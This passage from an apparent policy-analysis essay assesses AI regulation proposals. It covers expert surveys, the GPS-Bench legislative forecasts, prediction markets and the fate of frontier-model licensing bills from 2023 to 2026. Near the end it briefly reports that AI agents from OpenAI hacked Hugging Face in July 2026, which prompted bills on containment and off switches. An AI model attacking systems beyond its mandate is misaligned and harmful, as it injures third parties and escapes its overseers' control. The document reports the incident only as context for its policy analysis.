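Researchers can avoid much of this by telling experts what to assume. Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts. The study was about risks, but its method would carry over to policies. As MIT Sloan describes it, the experts judged the risks from 2025 to 2030 under two scenarios, one in which governments and organizations carry on as they are and one in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The catastrophes they considered included ones that could cause more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. According to MIT FutureTech, the experts had detailed definitions for each level of harm in ten categories. For example, "negligible" property damage meant less than $10,000.

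A questionnaire about the training license might look like this. The numbers are placeholders, and a real questionnaire would also have to define its terms.

| What the analyst wants to know | What she asks |
|---|---|
| Value if adopted | Assume that a federal license for training runs above 10^26 operations takes effect in January 2028, with 200 inspectors and tests that catch nine in ten dangerous models. Compared with no new federal law, how much would it change the chance of an AI disaster that kills more than a million people by 2033? |
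| Technical feasibility | What is the chance that a team with $50 million could build such tests by January 2028? |
| Institutional feasibility | If Congress passed the license and paid for 200 inspectors, what is the chance that the agency would have hired them by January 2028? |
| Chance of adoption | What is the chance that such a license becomes law by the end of 2027? |
| Value of support | How would a $10 million campaign for the license change that chance, and the chance of a disclosure law? |

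Experts answer the value question assuming that the tests and inspectors are in place, so they don't lower their answers for obstacles that the next two questions cover. The analyst can then combine the answers without counting an obstacle twice, but she would also need an estimate of how much a license with weaker tests would achieve.

Separate answers can also reveal differences that a single feasibility score would hide. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the tests can be built and a 10 percent chance that Congress acts, while another reverses the two figures. Both would give a working license about a 9 percent chance, and both might mark it "unlikely" on a five-point scale. Supporters need votes if the first expert is right, but should fund research on tests if the second is.

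Few people are qualified to answer every question. Test designers know little about committee votes, and congressional staff may not know how well a test detects dangerous abilities. The analyst could put each question to the people who know most about it and let everyone else answer "don't know," as Schuett and colleagues did.

She could also measure the hidden discount with an experiment. Half of the experts, chosen at random, would rate the license's desirability after reading that Congress had already passed it. The other half would rate the same license described as a proposal. If the first group's ratings averaged 60 out of 100 and the second group's averaged 45, the second group had probably lowered its ratings by about 15 points because of doubts that Congress would pass the license. A panel of 22 would be too small to detect this difference reliably, but one the size of Saeri and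 colleagues' might be large enough.

Another advantage of the adoption question is that the analyst could compare each expert's forecast with what Congress had done by the end of 2027, and rely less next time on those who were badly wrong. She could not check answers to the value question this way if Congress never adopted the license, because nobody would find out what the license would have done.

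## Forecasts and simulations of whether a measure will pass

An expert who gives the training license an 8 percent chance of becoming law may be guessing, so it helps to compare the estimate with how often similar bills have passed. Le and colleagues, who built GPS-Bench, went through official records of 82,967 bills from the six Congresses since 2015 and found 558 related to AI. By September 2026, 14 of those, or about 2.5 percent, had become law.

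### How often AI bills pass

The 2.5 percent rate is a useful starting point, but it is probably too low. The latest of the six Congresses doesn't end until January 3, 2027, so some of its bills could still become law. If 200 of the 558 bills were still pending, the rate among finished bills would be 14 in 358, or 3.9 percent.

The count can also miss proposals that become law as part of a larger bill. In May 2025, the House put a ban on enforcing state AI regulations into H.R. 1, a budget bill. Good Judgment Open's forecasting question about the ban, *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025), explains that senators can't filibuster a budget bill of this kind, so the ban faced a lower hurdle than it would have on its own. The Senate still removed it by 99 votes to 1 (The Markup, 2025). If the ban had stayed in, it would have become law, but the count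 would have recorded a separate bill with the same wording as a failure. Conversely, the count might treat a huge law as an AI law because of one short section.

Sponsors often introduce the same proposal in both chambers, and usually only one of the two bills can become law. The proposal is then more likely to become law than either bill is.

It is harder to decide which bills to compare the license with. MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* counted 694 AI bills in 45 states in 2024, and 90 of them (13 percent) had become law by the fall. But a rule about political deepfakes and a license to train frontier models both count as AI bills, so either one's chance of passing may be far from that average.

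The rate also depends on how far a bill has got. While Governor Newsom was considering SB-1047, someone asked in the forum thread *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* why traders thought a veto so likely when the usual veto rate was about 15 percent. Others replied that this bill was unusual because Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had publicly opposed it, and Newsom might have wanted technology companies' support for a national career. One person put the chance of a veto at 80 percent and another at about 60 percent, and Newsom did veto the bill. One veto can't prove any of these estimates right, but the people who replied used the base rate sensibly by considering how this bill differed from the ones behind the average.

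### Asking a language model

GPS-Bench tests how well a language model can predict whether a measure passed or failed. The model receives the measure's name and a summary, from which Le and colleagues have removed words such as "enacted" and "vetoed". In some runs it also receives a list of dated events that preceded the measure. The measures in the test date from 2024 or later, and the main model's training data is supposed to end in September 2021.

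Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because a forecaster who predicted failure for all 558 AI bills in Congress would be right 97.5 percent of the time. Le and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that the model predicts correctly. A forecaster who always predicts failure scores 0.5, the average of 0 for successes and 1 for failures.

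The model scored 0.80 when given only the bill and 0.89 when also given the earlier events, presumably because those events carry information about political timing. But a simple rule based only on the jurisdiction scored 0.86, higher than the model given only the bill. The measures come from many jurisdictions, and adoption is much more common in some than in others.

A rule like this can't help an analyst compare two bills in the same Congress, because it gives the same answer for both. She needs to know how well the model can distinguish between US bills, and the evidence on that is poor. In a test on 329 US bills, three models that saw only the titles scored between 0.51 and 0.55, close to chance. Le and colleagues withheld the summaries in that test because they reveal the outcome of most US bills. Similar clues may have helped the main model reach 0.80. But titles contain little information,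 so a model given a summary without those clues might score higher than 0.55.

Even if the 0.89 is real, it would leave a lot of doubt about any one bill. Suppose a model correctly predicts 89 percent of the bills that pass and 89 percent of those that fail, and Congress passes 25 of every 1,000 AI bills. The model would predict success for about 22 of those 25, but also for about 107 of the 975 that fail. Only about 17 percent of the bills it predicted would pass would become law. That is much higher than the 2.5 percent rate for all AI bills, but a funder would be seriously mistaken to treat a prediction of "will pass" as nearly certain.

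The model's training data may also have included the outcomes. When Le and colleagues asked directly about six outcomes from 2023 or later, the main model got four right, even though its training data supposedly ended in 2021. A newer model got all six right. They report a score of 0.96 for a version that adds simulated discussions between the affected parties, but they treat that score as contaminated.

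A clean test needs measures that are newer than the model but already decided. Few such measures exist, and failures are especially scarce because a bill usually counts as failed only when its legislature adjourns, while a success is visible at once. Le and colleagues found only three such failures. They have stored 68 dated forecasts to score after the current Congress ends. If those measures pass at the historical rate of 2.5 percent, we would expect fewer than two to become law. That result would show whether a model predicts success too often, but not whether it can identify which measures will pass.

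### Forty-eight past decisions

An earlier pilot of the system gave probabilities, which are more useful to a funder than a yes or no. Language models played politicians, voters, companies and other interested parties, and each took a position on a measure from −2 to +2. A simulated government then weighted these positions by electoral power and gave a chance of adoption. Le and colleagues say that GPS-Bench has superseded the pilot and that they include it only as a record, so its results are weaker evidence than the main ones.

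The pilot was right about 37 of 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025, or 77 percent, and its Brier score was 0.11. The Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened, counting adoption as 1 and failure as 0:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A lower score is better. For example, the pilot gave a 35 percent chance to a bill resembling SB-1047, which failed, so it scored 0.35², or 0.12. It gave an 82 percent chance to a ban on AI voices in unsolicited robocalls, which went ahead, so it scored 0.18², or 0.03. Someone who always forecasts 50 percent scores 0.25.

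The pilot's lead, with a score of 0.11, is smaller than it first appears because Le and colleagues scored partial and pending outcomes as 0.5. They counted the forecast as correct in these cases if it was between 25 and 75 percent. Six of the 28 decisions they list are partial or pending. Someone who always says 50 percent would have no error on those six and would score about 0.20 on the whole list.

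The sample also has a far higher share of adopted measures than a typical session of Congress, with 13 of its 22 settled decisions ending in adoption. A forecaster who gave each of the 558 AI bills in Congress a 2.5 percent chance would have a Brier score of about 0.02, so a score of 0.11 there would be bad. Accuracy in the pilot fell from 95 percent when the parties' incentives were clear to 66 percent in the harder cases, where people most want a forecast.

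Many of the 48 decisions were well known, and a model could have recognized them even from neutral descriptions. Rewording the descriptions changed only four of the predictions, but that doesn't rule out recognition. Le and colleagues therefore tried eight invented cases and five real ones with the main incentives reversed. The system gave the expected answer to all 13, but the researchers had decided what those answers should be. The tests therefore show that the system follows their theory of politics, not that the theory is correct.

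### A score that leaves out the size of the harm

Le and colleagues also multiplied each measure's chance of adoption by its effectiveness, which they rated as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. They gave a high rating to measures that would supply a missing control, such as enforcement.

| Measure | Chance of adoption | Effectiveness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI voices in robocalls | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
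| Disclosure of deepfakes in elections | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Audits for discrimination | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Voluntary commitments by companies | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| License for frontier models | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| Broad liability for AI harms | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

This resembles probability-weighted evaluation, but one factor is missing. Effectiveness here means how well a measure would deal with its own problem, and nothing in the score represents the size of that problem. The license and the deepfake rule both get 0.8, although a frontier license is meant to prevent catastrophes. Write H for the harm that a fully effective measure would prevent. The full calculation is then

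value = chance of adoption × effectiveness × H

With these figures, the license is worth more than the deepfake rule if its H is over nine times as large, and more than the voluntary commitments if its H is about 2.7 times as large as theirs. Anyone who thinks frontier AI could cause a disaster would probably think both conditions hold and reverse the published order. So the score can't rank measures by benefit, but it may still help a sponsor who has already chosen a problem and wants a measure that could both pass and work.

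A separate score in the same paper does include a rating of how much each measure reduces risk. The license scores 0.03, and voluntary commitments score near zero even though they pass easily. Phasing in the license over three years and adding support for workers raises its score to 0.19. The phased-in license therefore scores higher than the voluntary commitments, although in the table the commitments score almost three times as high as the license.

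The rise from 0.03 to 0.19 is not a rise in the chance of adoption. Le and colleagues give the original license a 4 percent chance of adoption in this example and don't publish a figure for the phased-in version. The rise suggests that a phase-in may be worth trying, but a sponsor can't use it to calculate how many votes the phase-in would win.

### The same license after an attack

The pilot also produced forecasts for different political conditions. A license requirement for frontier training in 2028 had an 8 percent chance of passing if AI remained a minor issue, 72 percent if voters blamed AI for high unemployment, and 82 percent after a simulated attack on the power grid. In a shrinking economy, its chance stayed at 8 percent, while the chance of a lighter rule that only required developers to report large training runs rose from 18 to 72 percent.

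Le and colleagues warn that these are scenario estimates, not empirical predictions, and that the order and the direction of change matter more than the exact values. The estimates are also coarse. The pilot made ten, for two measures under five sets of conditions, but they include only five different values (8, 18, 62, 72 and 82 percent). A system this coarse probably can't distinguish an 8 percent chance from a 10 percent chance, a difference that was enough to put the license ahead of the disclosure law in the earlier comparison.

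An attack would plausibly make licensing much easier to pass, but a funder who used the 82 percent figure would have to estimate separately how valuable licensing would be after an attack, as in the covariance example.

### What traders expected

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a forecast. Unlike Hanson's decision markets, these markets don't estimate whether the event would be good. Several of the records on AI bills come from Manifold, where people trade mostly with play money. In Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, traders put the chance of a veto at 77 percent nine days before Newsom vetoed the bill. Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* covered the following year. People trade with real money on Polymarket, and *Current Trends in AI Legislation and Investor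 Sentiment* (Miller, 2026) reported a price there for a federal bill. Each price in the table is from the date shown or shortly before.

| Event | Price | Market and date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-1047 becomes law | 26% | Manifold, September 20, 2024 | Newsom vetoed it on September 29 |
| California passes an AI safety bill in 2025 | 51% | Manifold, January 31, 2025 | Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29 |
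| The same | 52% | Manifold, September 13, 2025 | The same |
| The United States or California requires licenses to train large models before 2026 | 21% | Manifold, June 8, 2025 | Neither did |
| A federal AI safety bill becomes law by 2027 | 13% | Polymarket, reported by Miller, May 30, 2026 | None by mid-October 2026 |

The traders leaned the right way on SB-1047, when they had plenty of recent news to work with. They did less well on California's 2025 bill. In September, about two weeks before the signing announced in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the price was almost the same as in January. Manifold showed only 17 traders in that market when it closed, so the price may just have been stale. Polymarket's market on SB-1047 had 519 traders and $554,000 in trades, according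 to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket. People have more reason to correct a bad price when more money is at stake.

The 21 percent for a training license looks too high even without hindsight. At about the same time, traders on Manifold gave California an 18 percent chance of restricting the training of new advanced AI before 2030. If Congress had a 5 percent chance of requiring licenses before 2026, California would have needed at least a 16 percent chance of doing so in those seven months, leaving only 2 points for the next four years. Traders had little incentive to bet against the license, because they would have won only a little play money months later.

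Forecasts made after an event can make a crowd look more accurate than it was. Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047 … be enacted before October 1, 2024?* (2024) drew 118 forecasters and ended with a 1 percent chance that SB-1047 would be enacted, but it closed the day after the veto. Good Judgment Open shows a 3 percent chance that the Senate would pass the ban on state AI laws. That figure had not changed for a month, but the question had been open for only 25 days when the Senate rejected the ban, so the 3 percent probably came after the vote.

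A forecast also means little without the question's exact terms. Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* would have resolved yes for a weakened bill unless legislators had gutted it. Good Judgment Open's question on the ban on state AI laws would have resolved yes if the Senate passed a ban of any length before 2026. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* required the House's ten-year ban to pass both chambers and get the president's signature within weeks. That was much less likely than the Senate passing a ban of any length, even though both questions were about the same proposal.

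Market titles can be especially misleading. In 2025, Polymarket also ran a market on a federal "AI safety bill". According to Struct, a law that only kept AI from interacting with customers in some applications could have satisfied its terms. If the market behind the table's 13 percent has equally broad terms, the chance of a federal training license must be lower than that. Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* describes another market that would pay out for a qualifying law anywhere in the United States, so even a high price there would be weak evidence that Congress will pass one.

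### Changing the weights changes the policy

Some researchers use simulations to recommend policies without forecasting whether those policies will pass. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, looked for the best combinations of measures that members of the public had suggested against political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism caused by generative AI. The 31 suggestions on political manipulation alone allow more than two billion combinations.

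To assess a combination, a language model rewrote short stories about the harm as if those measures were in force. A model then rated how severe and widespread the harm was in each version. The researchers rated the cost of each measure themselves, and members of the public had rated how strongly they supported it and how urgent they thought it was. The score for a combination was

score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public priority

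where α, β and γ are weights that the user chooses. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so a search program repeatedly mixed the higher-scoring ones to find better ones. The table shows results across the three harms. Severity is on a five-point scale.

| What counted | Measures recommended | Average fall in severity |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, cost and public priority equally | 1 to 2 | 1.28 |
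| Half harm, a quarter each for the others | 3 to 8 | 1.58 |
| Harm and cost equally | 2 to 4 | 1.67 |
| Harm and public priority equally | 3 to 13 | 1.73 |
| Harm alone | 7 to 15 | 1.76 |

The possible measures and their ratings were the same throughout, so the large differences come mainly from the weights. For example, with equal weights, the program recommended only one measure against political manipulation, which was to make technology companies more open about their use of data, whereas it would have recommended a long list to someone who cared only about harm.

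This is partly due to how the score works. It adds up the costs of all the measures but averages their public priority, so an extra measure always adds cost but raises the average priority only if the public wants it more than the others. This favors short lists whenever cost counts. Longer lists also reduced severity only slightly more. When harm and cost counted equally, the lists averaged about three measures and achieved 95 percent of the reduction in severity that about 11 measures achieved when only harm counted.

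When the program didn't count cost, it sometimes recommended measures that the researchers had rated legally or technically impossible, such as making it illegal to use AI to misrepresent the facts. Barnett and colleagues advise removing such measures from the start instead of treating impossibility as a high cost, which fits Lawford-Smith's account of hard constraints. But a single expert's objection was enough to rule a measure out, so a mistaken expert could remove a good option.

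A high score or priority rating does not measure the chance of adoption, since legislators may ignore what the public wants. The harm reduction is a model's estimate of how readers would perceive a story, not a measured benefit, and human readers often disagreed about the same stories. Barnett and colleagues present the method as a way to find options that deserve closer study. It is reasonable for that purpose, as long as its users publish results for several sets of weights.

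### When a forecast is good enough to use as a weight

A forecast can be multiplied by a value only if both refer to the same event. The 2025 market paid out because of California's SB 53, which is a transparency law. Multiplying that market's 51 percent by the 100 points of a training license would treat the license as if it were as likely to pass as a much weaker law.

The forecaster should also have a good record on similar questions, with predictions made before the outcomes were known. Her predictions should be more accurate than giving every bill the base rate, and about one in ten of the events she gives a 10 percent chance should happen. Checking this takes a lot of evidence when events are rare. If one forecaster's 8 percent predictions come true 8 percent of the time and another's only 4 percent of the time, it would take about 300 settled predictions from each to tell them apart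 reliably. The pilot's 48 decisions and the handful of market prices on AI bills are far too few.

A funder could estimate the value of supporting a measure by running a simulation with and without her campaign, but nobody has shown that GPS-Bench or its pilot can predict such a small change in the measure's chances.

An imprecise forecast can be good enough if every plausible figure leads to the same decision. For the training license, the base rate is 2.5 percent, the pilot gave 4 and 8 percent, and the market gave 21 percent. These figures cover different periods and measures, but they give a rough range. An analyst might use them to rank the license against the disclosure law from the earlier example, which has a probability-weighted value of 9 points. If the license is worth 100 points when adopted, it needs a 9 percent chance of adoption to match the disclosure law. The forecasts fall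 on both sides of that, so a better forecast would help her rank the two. If the license is worth 1,000 points, it needs only a 0.9 percent chance and ranks first on every forecast. If it is worth 30 points, it needs a 30 percent chance and ranks second on every forecast.

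## What happened to licensing and compute-threshold proposals, 2023 to 2026

By early December 2026, no proposal to license frontier AI developers or their models had become law in the United States. A forecaster who gave licensing an 8 percent chance and one who gave it 40 percent would both have considered this the more likely outcome. Compute thresholds did better, mainly where legislators attached lighter duties to them. Congress can still act before its term ends in January.

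| Measure | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order (2023) | Developers report training runs above 10^26 operations | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Developers test models above 10^25 operations and reduce their risks | In force, with penalties available since August 2026 |
| California's SB-1047 (2024) | Developers follow safety plans, undergo audits and hold back models that are too dangerous | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
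| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers publish safety plans and report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023) | Developers of advanced models get a license | An outline that Congress never enacted |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Developers submit models for federal testing | Not enacted |
| White House clearance (May 2026) | The government approves certain models before release | Not adopted |
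| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Large developers undergo audits, and the government can suspend a model | Not enacted, and its cosponsor is rewriting it |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | States stop enforcing their AI laws | The Senate removed it from H.R. 1 |

### A reporting duty that lasted 15 months

In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to share the results of safety tests and explain how they protected the model from theft. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, so he didn't need a vote in Congress. Trump promised that December to cancel the order and did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

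Someone rating the order in late 2023 could treat adoption as certain, so the main uncertainty was how long it would last. Most of its benefits would come later, because few developers had anything to report at first. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the best-known model of the time, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Repeal removes more of the benefit when a measure's benefits arrive late than when it works at once. Suppose the reporting duty would have produced 1 point of benefit before January 2025 and 20 points over the next four years. With even odds of a president who would revoke the order, its expected benefit was 11 points. Because it was revoked, it produced only 1.

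Drafters kept using the 10^26 figure after the order was revoked. It appears in SB-1047, SB 53, a failed Utah bill and two of the federal bills in the table. If the order made it easier for drafters to agree on a threshold, supporting the order was worth more than the 1 point. But reusing the figure doesn't show that any of these bills became more likely to pass. Without the order, drafters might have chosen a different number.

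### Europe's lower threshold

Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, although the developer can argue that its model doesn't. The developer must notify the Commission, test and secure the model, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. It doesn't need permission to release the model, so the Act doesn't license frontier developers.

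The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, order its withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An analyst who counted the threshold's full benefits from December 2023, when negotiators agreed on it, would have been more than two and a half years early.

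The agreement was hard to foresee. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct for these models instead of binding rules. A funder using probability-weighted evaluation that month might have given up on binding duties a few weeks before negotiators accepted them. Yet her money could have changed the chance of adoption most in a close negotiation like this one. The value of support would have been a better guide, although nobody could have measured it precisely during the talks.

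### What California kept

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB-1047 and the later SB 53. SB 53 kept the compute threshold but dropped most of SB-1047's proposed prohibitions on developers.

| | SB-1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations, if training cost over $100 million | Above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
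| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one | Write, follow and publish one |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
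| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

Anyone who thought SB-1047's audits and release rule would work should have given it a higher as-if-adopted rating than a transparency law. But traders gave SB-1047 a 26 percent chance and a California safety bill in 2025 about a 50 percent chance. At those odds, SB-1047 had to be worth nearly twice as much as a transparency law to have the higher probability-weighted value. A legislator using one rating and a funder using the other could therefore have correctly favored different bills.

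It is harder to say whether campaigning for SB-1047 helped SB 53. Newsom objected that SB-1047 covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and he appointed a group of experts to advise on something better. Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, so it is plausible that the failed bill helped SB 53 pass. But Newsom might have signed a transparency law a year earlier, in 2024, if Wiener had proposed one. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier safety laws too, but they can't serve as a comparison because their legislators had also watched the fight over SB-1047.

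### From licensing developers to licensing auditors

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for an independent body that would license companies developing advanced general-purpose models. An analyst could call licensing promising but couldn't give the outline a reliable as-if-adopted rating, because it didn't specify the tests a developer would have to pass. Those tests would largely determine what the license achieved.

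Their 2025 bill was more specific. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Department of Energy would test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers would have to hand over the model, its code and its training data on request. A developer who released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days of the bill's passage, the department would also have to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing.

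The 2025 bill comes close to requiring a license, but release would depend only on taking part in the program. Biometric Update describes the bill as setting no passing grade, so a developer could cooperate fully, get an alarming risk report and release the model anyway. A supporter of the 2023 outline who gave the 2025 bill the same score would have missed this difference. The bill's first year would probably have produced mostly information, and its larger benefits depended on a second law that Congress might never pass.

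The White House came closest to requiring a real license. In early May 2026, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about how fast AI could help attackers exploit software flaws, officials considered requiring government clearance before the release of certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, according to the National Law Review. The article advised developers to start planning for clearance immediately.

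The order issued in early June had a different emphasis. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) gives the order's title as Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026), citing the news site FedScoop, describes the order's federal reviews as voluntary. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that also relies on voluntary steps, such as safety assessments by internal and outside auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord allows for later regulation.

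The advice to plan for clearance could have been good even though no clearance rule was adopted. Suppose planning cost a developer $1 million and would have saved it $20 million in delays under such a rule. Planning was then worthwhile if the chance of the rule was above 5 percent. A funder who wanted clearance had a harder decision, because a president can adopt an order in a day and a campaign has only weeks to influence him. Years of work on a congressional bill would have helped her only if she could turn some of it into advice for the White House within those weeks.

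The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026, does create licenses, but for auditors. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would license independent verification organizations after checking their methods and their independence from the industry. A developer's duties would depend on its size:

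| Developer | Added duties |
|---|---|
| Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and report serious incidents |
| Also has over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan, and undergo a yearly audit |
| Also has over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Give a licensed organization continuing access to judge whether its safeguards are good enough |

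The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order.

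When nobody knows whether a model is safe, a license requirement makes the developer wait until it has satisfied the regulator, whereas the FRONTIER Act's suspension power would leave the model in use until the government has evidence against it. If officials could recognize only 60 percent of dangerous models in time, suspension could prevent at most 60 percent of the harm, however quickly they acted. The bill would also make suspension orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which is a drawback for anyone who still hopes for clearance by executive order.

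*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote of the full House in December. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that her version would require more incident reports and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. If the stronger bill loses Republican votes, a funder has to weigh the added requirements against the lost support.

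### When Washington overrides the states

Any state AI law could lose its value if the federal government displaced it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants a single national standard, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but that count exaggerates the opposition to the ban. Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's chief supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise failed. The vote did not end efforts at preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Republicans were already circulating new language in November, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

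That attempt failed too, and Trump used his executive powers instead. On December 11, 2025, he signed the order described in The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). It set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override laws like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these actions was a statute.

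Lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI may have led Colorado legislators to weaken the state's AI law sooner than they otherwise would have. In May 2026, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the lawsuits. But the state had already postponed the law in August 2025, months before Trump's order, because businesses and some legislators thought it would be too costly.

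In a February 2026 letter, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that HB 286, a transparency bill with a 10^26 threshold, was "unfixable." The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) credits the White House with helping to stop it. That explanation is more convincing here than in Colorado because the letter named the bill and went to someone who could block it. The bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent. He plans to bring the bill back, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

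How much is lost when federal law preempts a state law depends on what replaces it. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would have blocked for three years any state laws on how developers build models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The draft also included federal safety duties. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for catastrophic risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one.

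Suppose a state law is worth 30 points on its own and the federal duties are worth 40. The numbers are invented.

| What Congress does | Federal duties | What the state law adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Bans state laws and puts nothing in their place | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replaces state laws with federal duties | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Sets a federal floor | 40 | 5 | 45 |

If the chances of these four outcomes are 50, 10, 25 and 15 percent, the state law adds an average of 15.75 points, about half of what it would add if Congress were certain to do nothing. A state legislator would need that average to decide how much effort to put into the law. The calculation also shows why supporters of state laws could oppose the 2025 ban and still accept a strong federal replacement.

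The state law might also make Congress more likely to act. Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, and Khan describes an OpenAI plan to write recent state laws into federal law. Suppose passing the state law moves 5 percentage points of probability from "nothing" to "replaces state laws." The state law's value then rises only to 16.25 points, because the federal duties would replace the law that prompted them. The gain would be larger if the federal duties were much better than the state's.

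The July bill could leave a gap in protection because it gives large developers at least a year after enactment to publish a safety plan. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports mandatory audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. If SB 53 lapsed on the day the bill passed, Californians could lose up to a year of protection even though the federal law was better.

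### Did the incidents change the odds?

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. Within days, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act and a bill to require an off switch for advanced AI systems. The attack can't have inspired the FRONTIER Act's transparency duties, incident reports and independent verification, because Obernolte and Trahan had already included them in a draft published in June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared that draft with state laws.

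The attack did affect what some legislators asked for. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who cosponsors the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add language on containing AI systems and to hold a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Two other representatives cited the attack when they announced a bill on standards for AI agents (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). The legislators' own explanations are better evidence of the attack's influence than the order of events, though politicians also cite recent incidents to promote bills they already wanted.

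None of this produced a law that autumn. In September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, and Trump called the idea of AI destroying the world a hoax. Senate negotiators were working on the draft that Stan described, which would have let the government block unsafe models. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that their talks had stalled by the end of the month.

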